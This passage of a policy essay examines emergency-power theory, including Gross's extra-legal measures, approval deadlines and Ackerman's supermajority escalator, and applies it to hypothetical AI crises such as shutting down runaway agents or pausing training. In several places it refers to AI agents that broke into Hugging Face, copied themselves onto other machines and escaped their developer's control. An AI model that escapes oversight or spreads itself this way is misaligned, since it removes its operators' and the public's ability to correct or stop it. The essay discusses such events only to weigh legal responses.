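Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, largely agree with Schmitt about the weakness of law but think liberals worry too much about it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that Congress and the courts are too slow and too poorly informed to control a modern president, especially in a crisis. Politics still restrains him, because he needs votes, allies and public trust, and may lose them if people think he is abusing his power. A president who wants to keep that trust has a reason to limit himself, perhaps by appointing members of the other party or releasing information.

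Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, argued that American administrative law inevitably contains black and grey holes, and that hoping to remove them is utopian. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply, explains his reasoning. The many exceptions in the federal statute on agency procedure create the black holes. Courts create the grey ones when they apply flexible standards such as "reasonableness" more leniently during a crisis. Dyzenhaus wants judges to fill these holes, but Vermeule thinks they can't.

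The disagreement affects what Congress should put in an AI emergency law. If Dyzenhaus is right, Congress should focus most on requiring hearings, stated reasons and judicial review. If Posner and Vermeule are right, it should focus more on forcing the president to act in public, because voters will do more than judges to restrain him.

But law and politics are difficult to separate. The law professor Richard Pildes argued in a 2012 review of the book that a president may lose political support because people believe he has broken the law. The evidence also suggests that law has some force of its own. *The Bound Executive* found that courts and legislatures constrained many governments during the pandemic. In 2026, Judge Rita Lin's injunction blocked most of the government's ban on Anthropic, even though the government had invoked national security.

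Politics would probably be a weak check on emergency power in AI crises in particular. The public cannot easily judge a president's decision if the evidence is technical and secret, and it might support him in punishing an unpopular company. In the runaway-agent case, the government could disconnect thousands of machines before most voters heard that anything was wrong. Public opinion has more time to work in the dangerous-release case. The June order took a product away from an enormous number of users, but it ended after private negotiations, and there is little sign that public pressure decided the outcome. The political check should be strongest in the long-pause case, because developers, investors and customers would feel the losses every month and could organise against the pause.

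### Can a statute define an AI emergency?

Very little of this literature is about AI. In *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015), the computing scholar Dan McQuillan applied Agamben's idea to pervasive tracking and data-mining, which is a different problem from stopping a dangerous model. Any application of the dispute to an AI shutdown power is therefore an inference.

None of the three test cases requires the unlimited authority Schmitt had in mind. A government can disconnect infected servers or recall a model while elections, courts and newspapers continue. The more practical question is whether terms such as "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control" can limit the official who applies them.

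Drafters can make such terms fairly precise. California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law uses this definition for safety plans and reporting, and does not give anyone the power to shut down a model. Officials can count the victims after a disaster, but an emergency power is most useful beforehand, when they have to predict whether a model will contribute to one. Honest experts could disagree widely about that prediction even if they agree on the thresholds.

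"Loss of control" is even vaguer. OpenAI's staff could still shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so one official might reasonably call the escape a loss of control and another a serious security failure. Schmitt noticed the same problem with "public order", which he said looks different to a militaristic bureaucracy, a commercial community and a radical party. Bernie Sanders and the Cato Institute would likewise disagree about when AI had become a catastrophic risk.

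A trigger that describes an observable event would limit an official more effectively. Congress could, for example, allow emergency powers only when AI agents are running on computers without the owners' permission and the developer has failed to stop them within six hours. A judge could check both facts. But a narrow trigger would miss dangers its drafters had not imagined, so Schmitt's second premise is still partly right. Congress could add a broader trigger for unforeseen dangers, with stricter limits that would apply whatever the danger, such as a 72-hour maximum and a ban on orders that affect more than one named model.

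The law would also have to specify who judges whether the trigger has occurred. "Reasonable cause to believe" looked like an objective test until the judges in *Liversidge* accepted the minister's word that he had such cause. An AI statute could avoid this by requiring the court to decide for itself whether the event happened and by giving it access to the logs. A frightened judge might still defer to the government, but could less easily claim that the statute required it.

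### What independent experts can settle

Under a Roman-style division of roles, a panel of specialists, rather than the president's officials, would confirm that the trigger had been met. Schmitt would have doubted that this removed politics from the decision. In a preface dated November 1933, he wrote that any decision about whether something is unpolitical "is always a political decision". Someone would still have to choose the specialists, write their instructions and decide what counts as too dangerous.

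He was right about the last of these, but experts can still settle many of the facts. They can establish whether agents have copied themselves to other machines, or whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker models. An independent answer to the second question would have been very useful in June, when the only detailed public comparison came from Anthropic. Tests can show that a model completes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten, but not whether that is too many. Congress could set a limit in advance. The choice would still be political, but Congress would have made it in public, before anyone knew which company it would affect.

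Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal with expertise in law, immigration and security, is a partial precedent. It heard challenges from the foreign suspects Britain detained after 2001. Dyzenhaus treats it as a serious attempt to solve the problem that ordinary judges know too little about security. But he thinks the detainees remained in a legal black hole in one respect, because they still faced detention without charge for the foreseeable future. The tribunal's expertise could not make up for the excessive breadth of the detention power itself.

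A panel of AI assessors could become a grey hole if it saw only what the government or the developer chose to show it. The investigators from METR and Redwood who examined the Hugging Face break-in had to accept OpenAI's choice of dates. The government's own testing centre, CAISI, is part of the department that issued the June order. The panel would need its own right to obtain logs and a duty to publish at least a summary of its findings. If Congress let the president overrule the panel, he would then have to do so openly, and voters would know the experts had disagreed with him.

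## Should officials act first and seek the legislature's approval afterwards?

No American statute clearly lets an official order a cloud company to disconnect machines that rogue agents have taken over. An official facing that situation might act anyway and seek the legislature's approval afterwards. Two arrangements fit this description, and people often confuse them.

**After-the-fact ratification** concerns acts that were illegal, or at least unauthorised, at the time. An **approval deadline** applies to a lawful emergency measure, which lapses unless the legislature approves it within a set time. The difference matters most when the legislature refuses, because an official who acted illegally may then face a lawsuit or prosecution. If a statute authorised the measure, it ends, but the official has not broken the law.

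### Locke and the British acts of indemnity

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of acting without legal authority in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought the executive must have a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law, because legislators cannot foresee every danger and may be too slow to deal with one when it comes. In Locke's example, an official may have to pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. The owner of a server hijacked by rogue AI agents would be in much the same position as the owner of that house.

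Locke did not require anyone to approve a ruler's emergency action afterwards. A ruler used the power properly if he aimed at the public good, and the people showed their consent by putting up with it. If he abused it, they had no judge on earth to turn to and could only revolt, which is too drastic a way to review an order to disconnect computers.

The British Parliament found a better method, the act of indemnity, which protects people from the legal consequences of illegal acts they committed for the public good. In September 1766, after a bad harvest, the government banned wheat exports without legal authority while Parliament was not sitting. Lord Chatham, who led the government, cited Locke in defence of the ban, and his colleague Lord Camden called it at worst "a forty days' tyranny". Their opponents insisted that necessity had not made it lawful, and Parliament passed an act of indemnity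 that December. After the First World War, the Indemnity Act 1920 barred most lawsuits over what officials had done in good faith for the war effort, but let people claim compensation for property that officials had taken.

### Lincoln's appeal to Congress

Abraham Lincoln faced a similar problem in April 1861, when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in South Carolina. Congress was not due to meet until December, and Lincoln ran the war for three months without it, according to *Lincoln's Message to Congress*, a Library of Congress exhibition note. On 15 April he called a special session for 4 July. Part of the delay was therefore his own choice, although several states had not yet elected their representatives. In the meantime he took these steps:

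- On 15 April he called up 75,000 militia, which a law of 1795 allowed.
- On 19 April he announced a blockade of Southern ports.
- On 27 April he let the army suspend habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and Washington.
- On 3 May he enlarged the regular army and the navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise both.

He also had the Treasury advance $2 million to private citizens for war purchases, although Congress had not approved the money.

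When Congress met, Lincoln admitted that some of this might have been illegal. He told members that he had enlarged the forces, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public demanded it and it was necessary, and that he had trusted Congress to ratify the decision. He was less apologetic about habeas corpus. He asked whether he should let all the other laws go unenforced to avoid breaking one, and argued that he had not broken even that one, because the Constitution does not say who may suspend the right. He did not explain the $2 million to Congress until May 1862.

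Congress gave its approval on 6 August, the last day of the session, in a clause attached to a bill that raised soldiers' pay. The clause approved Lincoln's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if Congress had authorised them in advance. It did not mention habeas corpus. In 1863 Congress authorised the president to suspend it and gave officials a defence against lawsuits.

In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the owners of captured ships challenged the blockade, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. The majority held that a civil war already existed in fact, so the president could blockade the ports without waiting for Congress. It added that if he had needed approval, the August statute had supplied it. The dissenters thought that only Congress could put the country into a legal state of war, and that a later vote could not make the earlier captures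 lawful.

The majority's main point was that Lincoln had not needed ratification, though his supporters often cite the case as proof that ratification works. The case therefore offers little support to an official who breaks the law in the hope of a later vote.

### Gross's model of open illegality

The legal scholar Oren Gross turned this history into a general theory after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, starts from the observation that governments in a crisis do what they think necessary, whatever the constitution requires. If the law bends to allow it, the new powers tend to stay in the law after the crisis. He therefore proposes an "extra-legal measures" model:

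1. The law keeps its prohibition, with no exception for emergencies.
2. In an extreme case, an official may decide to break it for the public good.
3. The official openly admits what she did and gives her reasons.
4. The public decides, directly or through the legislature, whether to ratify the act.

If the public refuses to ratify the act, the official may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. Gross treats a failure to decide the same as a refusal. Forms of ratification include an act of indemnity, re-election, a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, and a pardon. Ratification may excuse the official without making the act legal, and the victims can still receive compensation.

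Gross's most useful example comes from the hostilities with France around 1800. Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports, but President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing *to or from* them. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship on its way from a French port, and its owners sued. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful and that Little had to pay. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. The owners received their money and the captain was spared financial ruin for obeying the president, without the Court changing the law to excuse the seizure.

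One objection to the model is that ratification may become automatic. Legislators who have just survived a crisis are unlikely to punish the people they think saved them, and few members of Congress in August 1861 would have voted against soldiers' pay. Gross replies that officials cannot know in advance how the vote will go, and that even a small risk of rejection makes them think harder before breaking the law. He points to General Andrew Jackson, who jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815 and personally had to pay a $1,000 fine, which Congress took 29 years to repay.

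That reply is weaker now than it was in 2003. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. An earlier ruling protected them from civil suits over such acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Gross accepts that the government almost always pays when someone wins damages from a federal official. A president who broke the law in an AI crisis would mainly risk impeachment or a lost election.

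Critics also fear that open lawbreaking damages the law. Gross quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who warned in 1928 that government teaches by example and that "Crime is contagious." Machiavelli worried similarly about republics that break their own rules for good reasons. Gross answers that an official who admits to breaking a rule at least acknowledges that the rule exists. In his view, a government does more harm when it stretches a statute to cover whatever it wants, because the public may not notice and the next government can use the same stretched reading.

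The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic illustrates Gross's point. Commerce claimed that letting a foreigner use a chatbot was an export. If nobody overturns that reading, a later administration can use it against another company without any crisis. Had Commerce admitted that it had no authority, its action would have created no such precedent. But governments have an obvious reason not to admit this, and Gross concedes that presidents since Lincoln have claimed to be acting lawfully. Because his model depends on such admissions, it will not restrain many officials.

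Gross's model has a further problem in an AI emergency, because he mostly imagines officials who can act alone. A police officer can torture a suspect and a captain can seize a ship, but an official who wants to stop rogue AI agents needs help from private cloud companies and network operators. If she tells them she has no legal authority, their lawyers may well advise them to refuse, since their customers could sue. The companies could still disconnect machines voluntarily, and their contracts often let them cut off a customer whose machines are attacking others. But a plan that needs every company to agree within hours could easily fail. A statute would let the official give a binding order and would protect the companies that obeyed it.

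### Britain's seven-day deadline

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a lawful way to act first, by making emergency regulations that override most other legislation. A minister must declare that the legal conditions for an emergency are met, that the regulations are appropriate and proportionate, and that they respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

Section 27 requires a minister to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away and not due back within five days, the Act requires it to meet within that time. Both Houses can also vote to end the regulations early.

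Even approved regulations last no more than 30 days, but ministers can make new ones. A Commons committee considered an amendment to limit this. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) records that a series of regulations for the same emergency would have lapsed after 90 days, with no more allowed. Parliament left that limit out of the Act.

No British government has used these powers. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* calls them a last resort. Even during COVID-19, ministers relied mainly on public health law, which gave them 28 days, excluding long parliamentary breaks, to get approval for urgent regulations. They imposed the first English lockdown on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not vote on it until 4 May. A committee of the UK Parliament later wrote that emergency powers are "lent, not granted", and complained that ministers had made most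 of the pandemic laws without full scrutiny and often without prior approval.

Ministers could avoid the strict deadline because another statute gave them nearly the same powers with a looser one. An American AI emergency law would have the same weakness if the Commerce Department could still switch off a model under export controls, with no deadline. Congress would need to apply the approval deadline to any federal order that shuts down a model in an emergency, whichever statute the government cites.

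### The War Powers Resolution and the Iran war

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting long wars without its consent. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to leave safely.

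This is an approval deadline on paper, but presidents have repeatedly found ways around it. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) describes two common methods:

- **Redefining the operation.** In 2011 President Obama argued that American air strikes in Libya no longer counted as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger.
- **Restarting the clock.** During a naval conflict with Iran in 1987–88, President Reagan treated each exchange of fire as a separate event, so the 60 days kept beginning again.

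President Trump did something similar in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, calculates that the 60-day limit ran out on 1 May. That day, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. But the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and it had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship on 19 April. The *Prize Cases*, which had helped Lincoln, counted against Trump because the Court had called a blockade conclusive evidence of war.

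Congress then tried to end the war by its own vote. The House passed a resolution in early June, and the Senate followed on 23 June by 50 to 48. It was the first time both chambers had told a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 law, according to Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force because it had not gone to the president to sign or veto, the defect the Supreme Court identified in *INS v. Chadha*. Trump ignored the resolution, as Murray reported in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. The Senate narrowly rejected another resolution in September, and a third failed by 48 to 51 on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

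Courts have not enforced the deadline either. Judges have dismissed earlier lawsuits, often because the members of Congress who brought them could not show a personal injury. Anderson thinks the law still has some effect. Presidents work hard to appear to comply, soldiers might have a better chance in court than legislators, and a president needs Congress to pay for a long war. Democrats are considering using this power over funding when they take control of Congress in January. Still, the deadline has had limited success, since it has mostly led to letters making inventive legal arguments.

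A deadline for legislative approval should limit officials more effectively when they give orders to a technology company than when they deploy an army. The president commands the army, and if neither he nor the courts act, nobody can bring it home. A cloud company must obey an order to disconnect customers only because a law requires it to. Once the order lapses, the company can reconnect them without asking a judge. Officials could still press the company informally, as the White House pressed OpenAI in June, but they could not punish it for disobeying an expired order.

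The drafters would need to avoid a word like "hostilities", which lets the government decide whether the deadline applies. The deadline should run from the date of the first order. If agents move to new machines, officials will need to issue further orders, but those should expire at the original deadline. Sixty days would also be far too long. The June order lasted eighteen days, so Congress would never have had to vote on it.

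### Why silence should end the measure

The legislature often does nothing, so the law has to set a default for that case. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues if the president renews it and Congress does not act. The president can veto a resolution to end the emergency, so thirty-four senators can keep it going by blocking an override.

With an approval deadline, the president's supporters must find a majority in each House instead, which puts the work on the side that wants the unusual power. Legislators must also take responsibility, because the measure lapses if they avoid a vote. The government is better placed to prepare a case than a company whose product it has just switched off, because it has the best information about the danger and the strongest motive to get a decision.

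One drawback is that a necessary measure might lapse because of an unrelated dispute. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, so a minority could let a real danger return. Congress can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline, with limited debate and no amendments. Banning amendments would also stop members from attaching the approval to a popular measure such as a pay rise, as they did in 1861. The Cato Institute has proposed a 14-day deadline for AI emergencies, and some constitutions require larger majorities for later renewals, but making measures lapse without approval matters even if Congress votes only once.

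### A runaway-agent case, hour by hour

Suppose that AI agents have copied themselves onto computers at several American cloud companies, and that Congress has already passed a law that lets an official disconnect machines once the developer fails to stop the agents within six hours. The law sets a 14-day deadline for Congress to approve the official's action.

| Time | What happens | What a refusal could undo |
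|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A cloud company reports the agents. The official tells the developer to stop them and requires everyone involved to keep their logs. | Almost everything, since companies can stop keeping the logs. |
| Hour 6 | The agents are still running. A panel of judges and specialists confirms this, and the official orders cloud companies to disconnect a list of machines. Both Houses receive the order and the reasons for it. | Owners can reconnect their machines, but cannot recover lost business or a hospital's cancelled operations. |
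| Day 3 | A judge hears the owners and the developer, and releases machines that have no agents on them. Technicians copy each infected disk before cleaning it. | Owners can restore their data from the copies. |
| Day 14 | The order lapses unless both Houses have approved it. | If someone has deleted the last copy of a model's weights, nobody can bring it back. |

The legislature plays no part in the first few hours because it could not act in time, given how fast OpenAI's agents spread in July. Even the panel's quick check delays the response, which is a good reason to let companies isolate infected machines voluntarily from the start. On day 14, the legislature votes on whether the government may continue, using evidence from the hearing on day 3.

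A vote provides real control only if the legislature can still change the outcome. The law should therefore let officials disconnect, copy and store things before the vote, but not destroy anything irreplaceable. They could delete the agents from a hijacked server if technicians keep a copy of the disk. But they should not delete the developer's own copy of the weights before the vote, because training a frontier model again would be very expensive and might not produce the same model, and investigators would lose their best way to find out what went wrong.

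A dangerous model connected to the internet is safe only once it is deleted, but officials could instead order the developer to keep the weights on an offline machine under a court's supervision. Someone could steal the weights or the court could be careless, but that risk seems worth taking for two weeks. If Congress later concludes that the model must be deleted, it can authorise the deletion in a separate vote.

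Officials may also exceed their powers during the crisis, for instance by wiping a hospital's servers without making copies, which would again raise the problem of ratification. Congress should vote separately on whether to continue the order and whether to forgive what officials did without authority, because members might reasonably support the first and reject the second. The hospital should receive compensation however Congress votes, as the owners of the *Flying Fish* did.

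### If the legislature cannot meet

An AI crisis might prevent a vote by grounding flights or disabling the networks that legislators use. If the deadline for approval still applies, the measure may lapse when the country most needs it, but suspending the deadline lets the government benefit from keeping legislators away. Weimar Germany's president dissolved parliament to save his decrees, and in 2020 a parliamentary recess gave British ministers extra weeks without a vote.

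*In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines how thirty-five American state constitutions address this problem. Each contains a continuity-of-government clause based on a model that the federal government circulated during the Cold War. The clauses typically let the legislature fill vacant offices quickly and take other steps to keep the government working after an enemy attack. Frazier notes that legislatures have rarely invoked them, so courts have not settled which events trigger them or what powers they grant. For example, it is unclear whether AI agents that escaped by accident from an American company would be an "enemy". He recommends that states clarify the clauses before a crisis.

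State clauses would not help Congress, which needs a majority of members in each chamber to do business. In 2005, the House of Representatives adopted a rule that allows a smaller quorum after a catastrophe, but it has never used the rule, and some scholars doubt that it is constitutional. The Senate has no equivalent. During the pandemic, the House let absent members vote through colleagues who were present. That approach would be more practical if flights were grounded.

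Germany's present constitution deals with war more fully. If an attack prevents parliament from meeting, a joint committee of 48 members, two-thirds from the lower house and one-third from the upper, can act in its place. Germany has never needed it. Congress could not easily copy this without a constitutional amendment, because under *Chadha* a committee cannot make law on Congress's behalf. But Congress could let a court extend an AI order once, for perhaps seven days, if the judges find that either House is physically unable to meet. During the extension, the official could keep machines disconnected but could not delete anything irreplaceable.

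## Can rising vote thresholds force an emergency to end?

Requiring the legislature to approve an emergency achieves little if the legislature approves it every time. Israel's parliament can renew the country's state of emergency each year by simple majority, and as of 2004 the emergency had been continuous since the country's founding. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a supermajority escalator, which requires a larger majority for each extension than for the last.

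He was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected more attacks on that scale and feared that politicians would pass repressive laws after each one and never repeal them. He proposed letting the government detain terrorism suspects for 45 to 60 days on weaker evidence than the criminal law requires, but only during a state of emergency that became steadily harder to extend.

### How the escalator works

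1. The executive declares an emergency and acts alone for up to one week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months need 60% of the vote.
4. The two months after that need 70%.
5. Every later extension, also of two months, needs 80%.

If a vote falls short, the emergency ends. A government could try to get around this by declaring a new emergency the next day, so the threshold for a new one would fall only gradually, from 80% to 70% after two months, then to 60%, and finally to a simple majority.

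A fixed end date would be simpler. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of up to 60 days, even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks this invites a government to break the law if it still faces a real danger when the time runs out. His escalator of rising vote thresholds lets an overwhelming majority keep extending the emergency.

He expects the rule to change how politicians behave well before a vote fails. Few legislators will oppose the government just after an attack. A few months later, a member who has already voted for the emergency twice can say that the president has the situation under control and that normal liberties should return. Because the threshold is high, a few such members are enough to block another extension. A president who knows he will soon need opposition votes also has a reason to use his powers with restraint, and his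 party can't easily campaign as the country's only saviour.

### The opposition, compensation and the courts

The escalator also gives the government a reason to hide its mistakes, since they could anger legislators whose votes it will soon need. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The majority would choose the chair from three opposition nominees. These committees would have immediate access to all government documents and decide which to publish. They would also report to the legislature before every vote, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish its findings within a year.

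In the United States, he counts the party that does not hold the presidency as the opposition, even when that party controls Congress. Committees like these would have been useful in June, when the Commerce Department published no reasons for its order against Anthropic. In an AI emergency, the committees would need access to company logs as well as government files.

Under Ackerman's scheme, the government would compensate everyone it detained and could not convict. He points out that American landowners get the market price when the government takes their land for a road, while 35 states paid nothing to innocent people they had imprisoned when he wrote. In 1988 Congress gave $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American interned during the Second World War. Allowing for interest, he puts this at $3.36 a day for someone held for two years. The money would come from the security services' own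 budget, which would give them a reason to find out quickly whom they had detained by mistake.

The same incentive would work well for an official who disconnects computers. If her agency had to pay the owners of clean machines, she would want technicians to check them soon. The incentive would work badly for a long pause in AI training, because compensating developers for lost profits could cost so much that the government would be afraid to order a pause at all.

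Ackerman thinks judges could not review the decision to declare an emergency in time, so they would mostly stay out of it. They would step in if a president needed 80 votes out of 100 to keep his emergency powers, got 75 and refused to give them up. A court can decide that case by counting votes, without judging how serious the danger is.

Judges would have a larger role in individual cases. A prosecutor would have to state the grounds for each detention at an early hearing and produce solid evidence after 45 to 60 days. Detainees would see a lawyer regularly, partly to enforce an absolute ban on torture. The government could not release a suspect at the deadline and immediately arrest him again without new evidence. An AI law could use a similar rule to stop an agency from reissuing an order it had failed to justify. It should not allow a 45-day wait for evidence, since an official who orders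 a company to withdraw a model ought to have technical evidence already.

### South Africa's version

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution already had a shorter escalator. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, for up to three months, needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members. Ackerman called this the first such rule in any constitution and traced it to the country's experience of continuing emergency rule under apartheid.

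He thought stopping at 60% was a mistake. In 1999 the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. By the 2024 election its share had fallen to about 40%, and the same rule would now require several parties to agree. How much a threshold restrains a government therefore depends on how many seats the governing party holds.

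The government avoided section 37 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted just over two years.

The legal scholar David Cole had warned of the same problem in the United States. A president with stronger powers under other laws has no reason to ask for an emergency that comes with tighter limits. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) agrees and argues that Congress must repeal enough of the competing powers to make the emergency law worth using. For AI, the obvious competing power is the use of export controls against American models, which would let the Commerce Department avoid these votes as well as an approval deadline.

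### A training pause in a 100-member chamber

Rising thresholds would seldom matter in a short AI emergency. On Ackerman's timetable, Congress would have voted once on the June order, by simple majority, and the order would have ended long before a vote required 60%. An emergency over runaway agents would probably also end before the second vote. The thresholds would make much difference only in the long-pause case.

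Suppose 85 members of a 100-member chamber vote to halt training of the most capable models, and support then falls by 8 votes every two months as the drawbacks of the halt grow. The numbers are invented, and real support would not fall so evenly.

| Time since first vote | Members in favour | Votes needed under the escalator | Result under the escalator | Result under simple majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
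| 0 months | 85 | 51 | Continues | Continues |
| 2 months | 77 | 60 | Continues | Continues |
| 4 months | 69 | 70 | Ends | Continues |
| 6 months | 61 | 80 | – | Continues |
| 8 months | 53 | 80 | – | Continues |
| 10 months | 45 | 80 | – | Ends |

Under the escalator, the pause ends after about four months, when renewal fails by one vote even though more than two-thirds of the chamber still supports it. With simple majorities, it would last about ten months. Under South Africa's rule, the votes would come three months apart, with 85, 73, 61 and 49 members in favour, so the pause would last about nine months. A simple majority on the same three-month timetable would produce the same result, so the 60% threshold makes no difference in this example.

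The number of members needed to end the pause falls from 50 at the first vote to 41 at the second, 31 at the third, and 21 from the fourth onwards. A developer that wants to resume training would find it much easier to persuade 21 members than 50.

Under the rule about new emergencies, the threshold for a fresh declaration would have dropped from 70% to 60% two months after the failed vote, so the 61 members still in favour could restart the pause. During the two-month gap, though, a developer might have finished a training run. Ackerman says that drafters can make the thresholds rise more slowly or lower the highest one. For AI they would probably have to do both.

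### Would legislators really say no?

The escalator works only if some legislators eventually vote against the government. Cole doubted that they would, because Congress usually gives the president what he asks for in a crisis. Ackerman agrees that this has broadly been true in the past and sees it as a reason to write the rules in calmer times.

He had also looked for potential opponents in the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, a broad expansion of security powers, soon after 11 September. The American Civil Liberties Union scored members of the House on 15 votes, including that one, and 115 of them took its side at least 80% of the time. That is about 26% of the House, more than the fifth or so who could block an extension at the top threshold. The scores are weak evidence of how members would vote after a second attack. But an AI pause would face commercial as well as principled opposition,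 so a blocking minority would probably be easier to find.

The law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge are more sceptical still in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). In passages that Ackerman quotes, they predict that declarations of emergency could become a "fairly empty political exercise". They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's research on group polarisation to suggest that a dominant opinion might overwhelm the doubters. Ackerman replies that Sunstein studied jurors, who are new to making such decisions, whereas politicians hear competing arguments every day. He adds that if high thresholds produced overwhelming majorities, veto overrides, which require two-thirds, would be more common. This is a good answer on polarisation, but members might still grant extensions out of habit. Angry constituents would give them some reason not to.

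Cole's main objection was moral. He thought it wrong to lock up innocent people to reassure a frightened public, and he cited the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as evidence of where such detention leads. Ackerman replies that he wants to prevent a second attack as well as calm people, and he compares his plan to a quarantine. In his example, a deadly virus escapes from a laboratory and takes 60 days to show up in tests. The government may isolate the neighbours even though each is probably healthy, provided that it treats them decently and pays them.

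The comparison with a virus carrier is weaker for suspected terrorists than for computers. A suspected terrorist may be the victim of prejudice or a grudge, while a virus carrier usually is not, and Ackerman admits that this makes abuse more likely. A server that shares a network with infected machines is much closer to the virus carrier. Isolating it may harm its owner but does not imprison anyone.

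Cole also argued that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman would still have the legislature vote on all of them together every two months, so that voters could see who was responsible. In an AI emergency, a single vote could force members to choose between ending an unnecessary ban on training and keeping a useful requirement to preserve logs. Separate votes on a few clearly named powers would be better, and voters could probably still follow them.

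Tribe and Gudridge have three broader complaints:

- **The powers are vague.** Detention is the central example, but it is unclear what else an emergency would allow and who would decide.
- **The plan sets aside too much.** They see constitutional law as a connected system, built up through long conflict, and doubt that a government can suspend parts of it for a few months without losing more than it intended.
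- **It relies on forgetting.** The plan treats the emergency as a break from normal law, so that its abuses do not become precedents. They think the memory of past wrongs is itself a valuable part of constitutional law.

The complaint about vagueness matters most for AI. In his reply, Ackerman lists other powers Congress might include, such as temporarily closing businesses and banning the sale of particular products. These powers could easily cover an AI laboratory and its models. The other two complaints have less force against an order that names one model and leaves everyone's constitutional rights in place.

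Tribe and Gudridge also question whether the plan is constitutional. They see a tension in calling a terrorist attack an invasion, so that Congress can suspend habeas corpus, while denying that it is war. They briefly add that setting supermajority rules for Congress by statute raises its own questions. Ackerman defends those rules by arguing that the Constitution reserves the suspension of habeas corpus for exceptional cases, so Congress may reasonably make itself harder to persuade.

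That defence would be hard to use for AI. Ackerman contrasts habeas corpus with taxation, a power the Constitution expects Congress to use all the time, and he had campaigned against a House rule requiring a 60% vote for tax increases. Regulating companies looks much more like taxation than like suspending habeas corpus. The House and Senate could each adopt the thresholds as internal rules instead, but a later majority could change them.

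He concedes that even a valid statute would not bind a determined Congress. In the worked example, the 69 members who lost the third vote could try to repeal the escalator by simple majority. He hopes that the public would see this as panic and that each failed attempt would strengthen the law. But repeal might not look like panic if 69 members thought an arbitrary rule was exposing the country to a growing danger.

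### Reassurance and existential threats

Ackerman distinguishes two reasons for emergency power. The traditional one, which he calls existential, is that an invasion or a powerful conspiracy may destroy the state, so the government needs almost any means to survive. His own is reassurance. A terrorist attack can kill many people but leaves the government standing, and the government must then show frightened citizens that it is back in control and is taking effective steps against a second attack. He thinks the main danger is that the government becomes too strong in the long run, and he designed the escalator to prevent that.

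He accepts that unlimited powers may be a plausible response to an existential threat, and he leaves open whether the escalator's rising thresholds should apply in a war. He also thinks a constitution should treat different emergencies differently. Canada's Emergencies Act, for example, requires parliament to renew a public order emergency every 30 days but a war emergency only every 120 days.

By "existential" he means a threat to the state, whereas people who worry about AI often mean human extinction. An uncontrollable AI system might threaten both. If it did, his central assumption that the country will survive and have time to regret its overreaction would no longer hold, and ending a protective measure too early could be an irreversible mistake.

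But people disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, as the dispute between Bernie Sanders and the Cato Institute showed. If a government could avoid the rising vote thresholds by calling a danger existential, it would have a strong incentive to do so. A legislature that wanted a separate track for extreme AI threats would need to prevent the president from deciding which threats qualify.

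Ackerman's trigger for an emergency fits AI badly too. He would allow an emergency only after an actual attack that kills large numbers of civilians and threatens to recur. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would not qualify. He insists on a real attack because security services always report serious threats, so a leader could cite one at any time. He warns of the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who declared an emergency in 1975 after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing.

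Ackerman quotes Tribe and Gudridge's objection that such a high bar poorly serves his own aim of reassurance. He answers that politicians and the public can weigh the risk fairly sensibly when no major attack has happened for some time. If that is also true of AI, a pause that begins before any disaster should not be an emergency measure.

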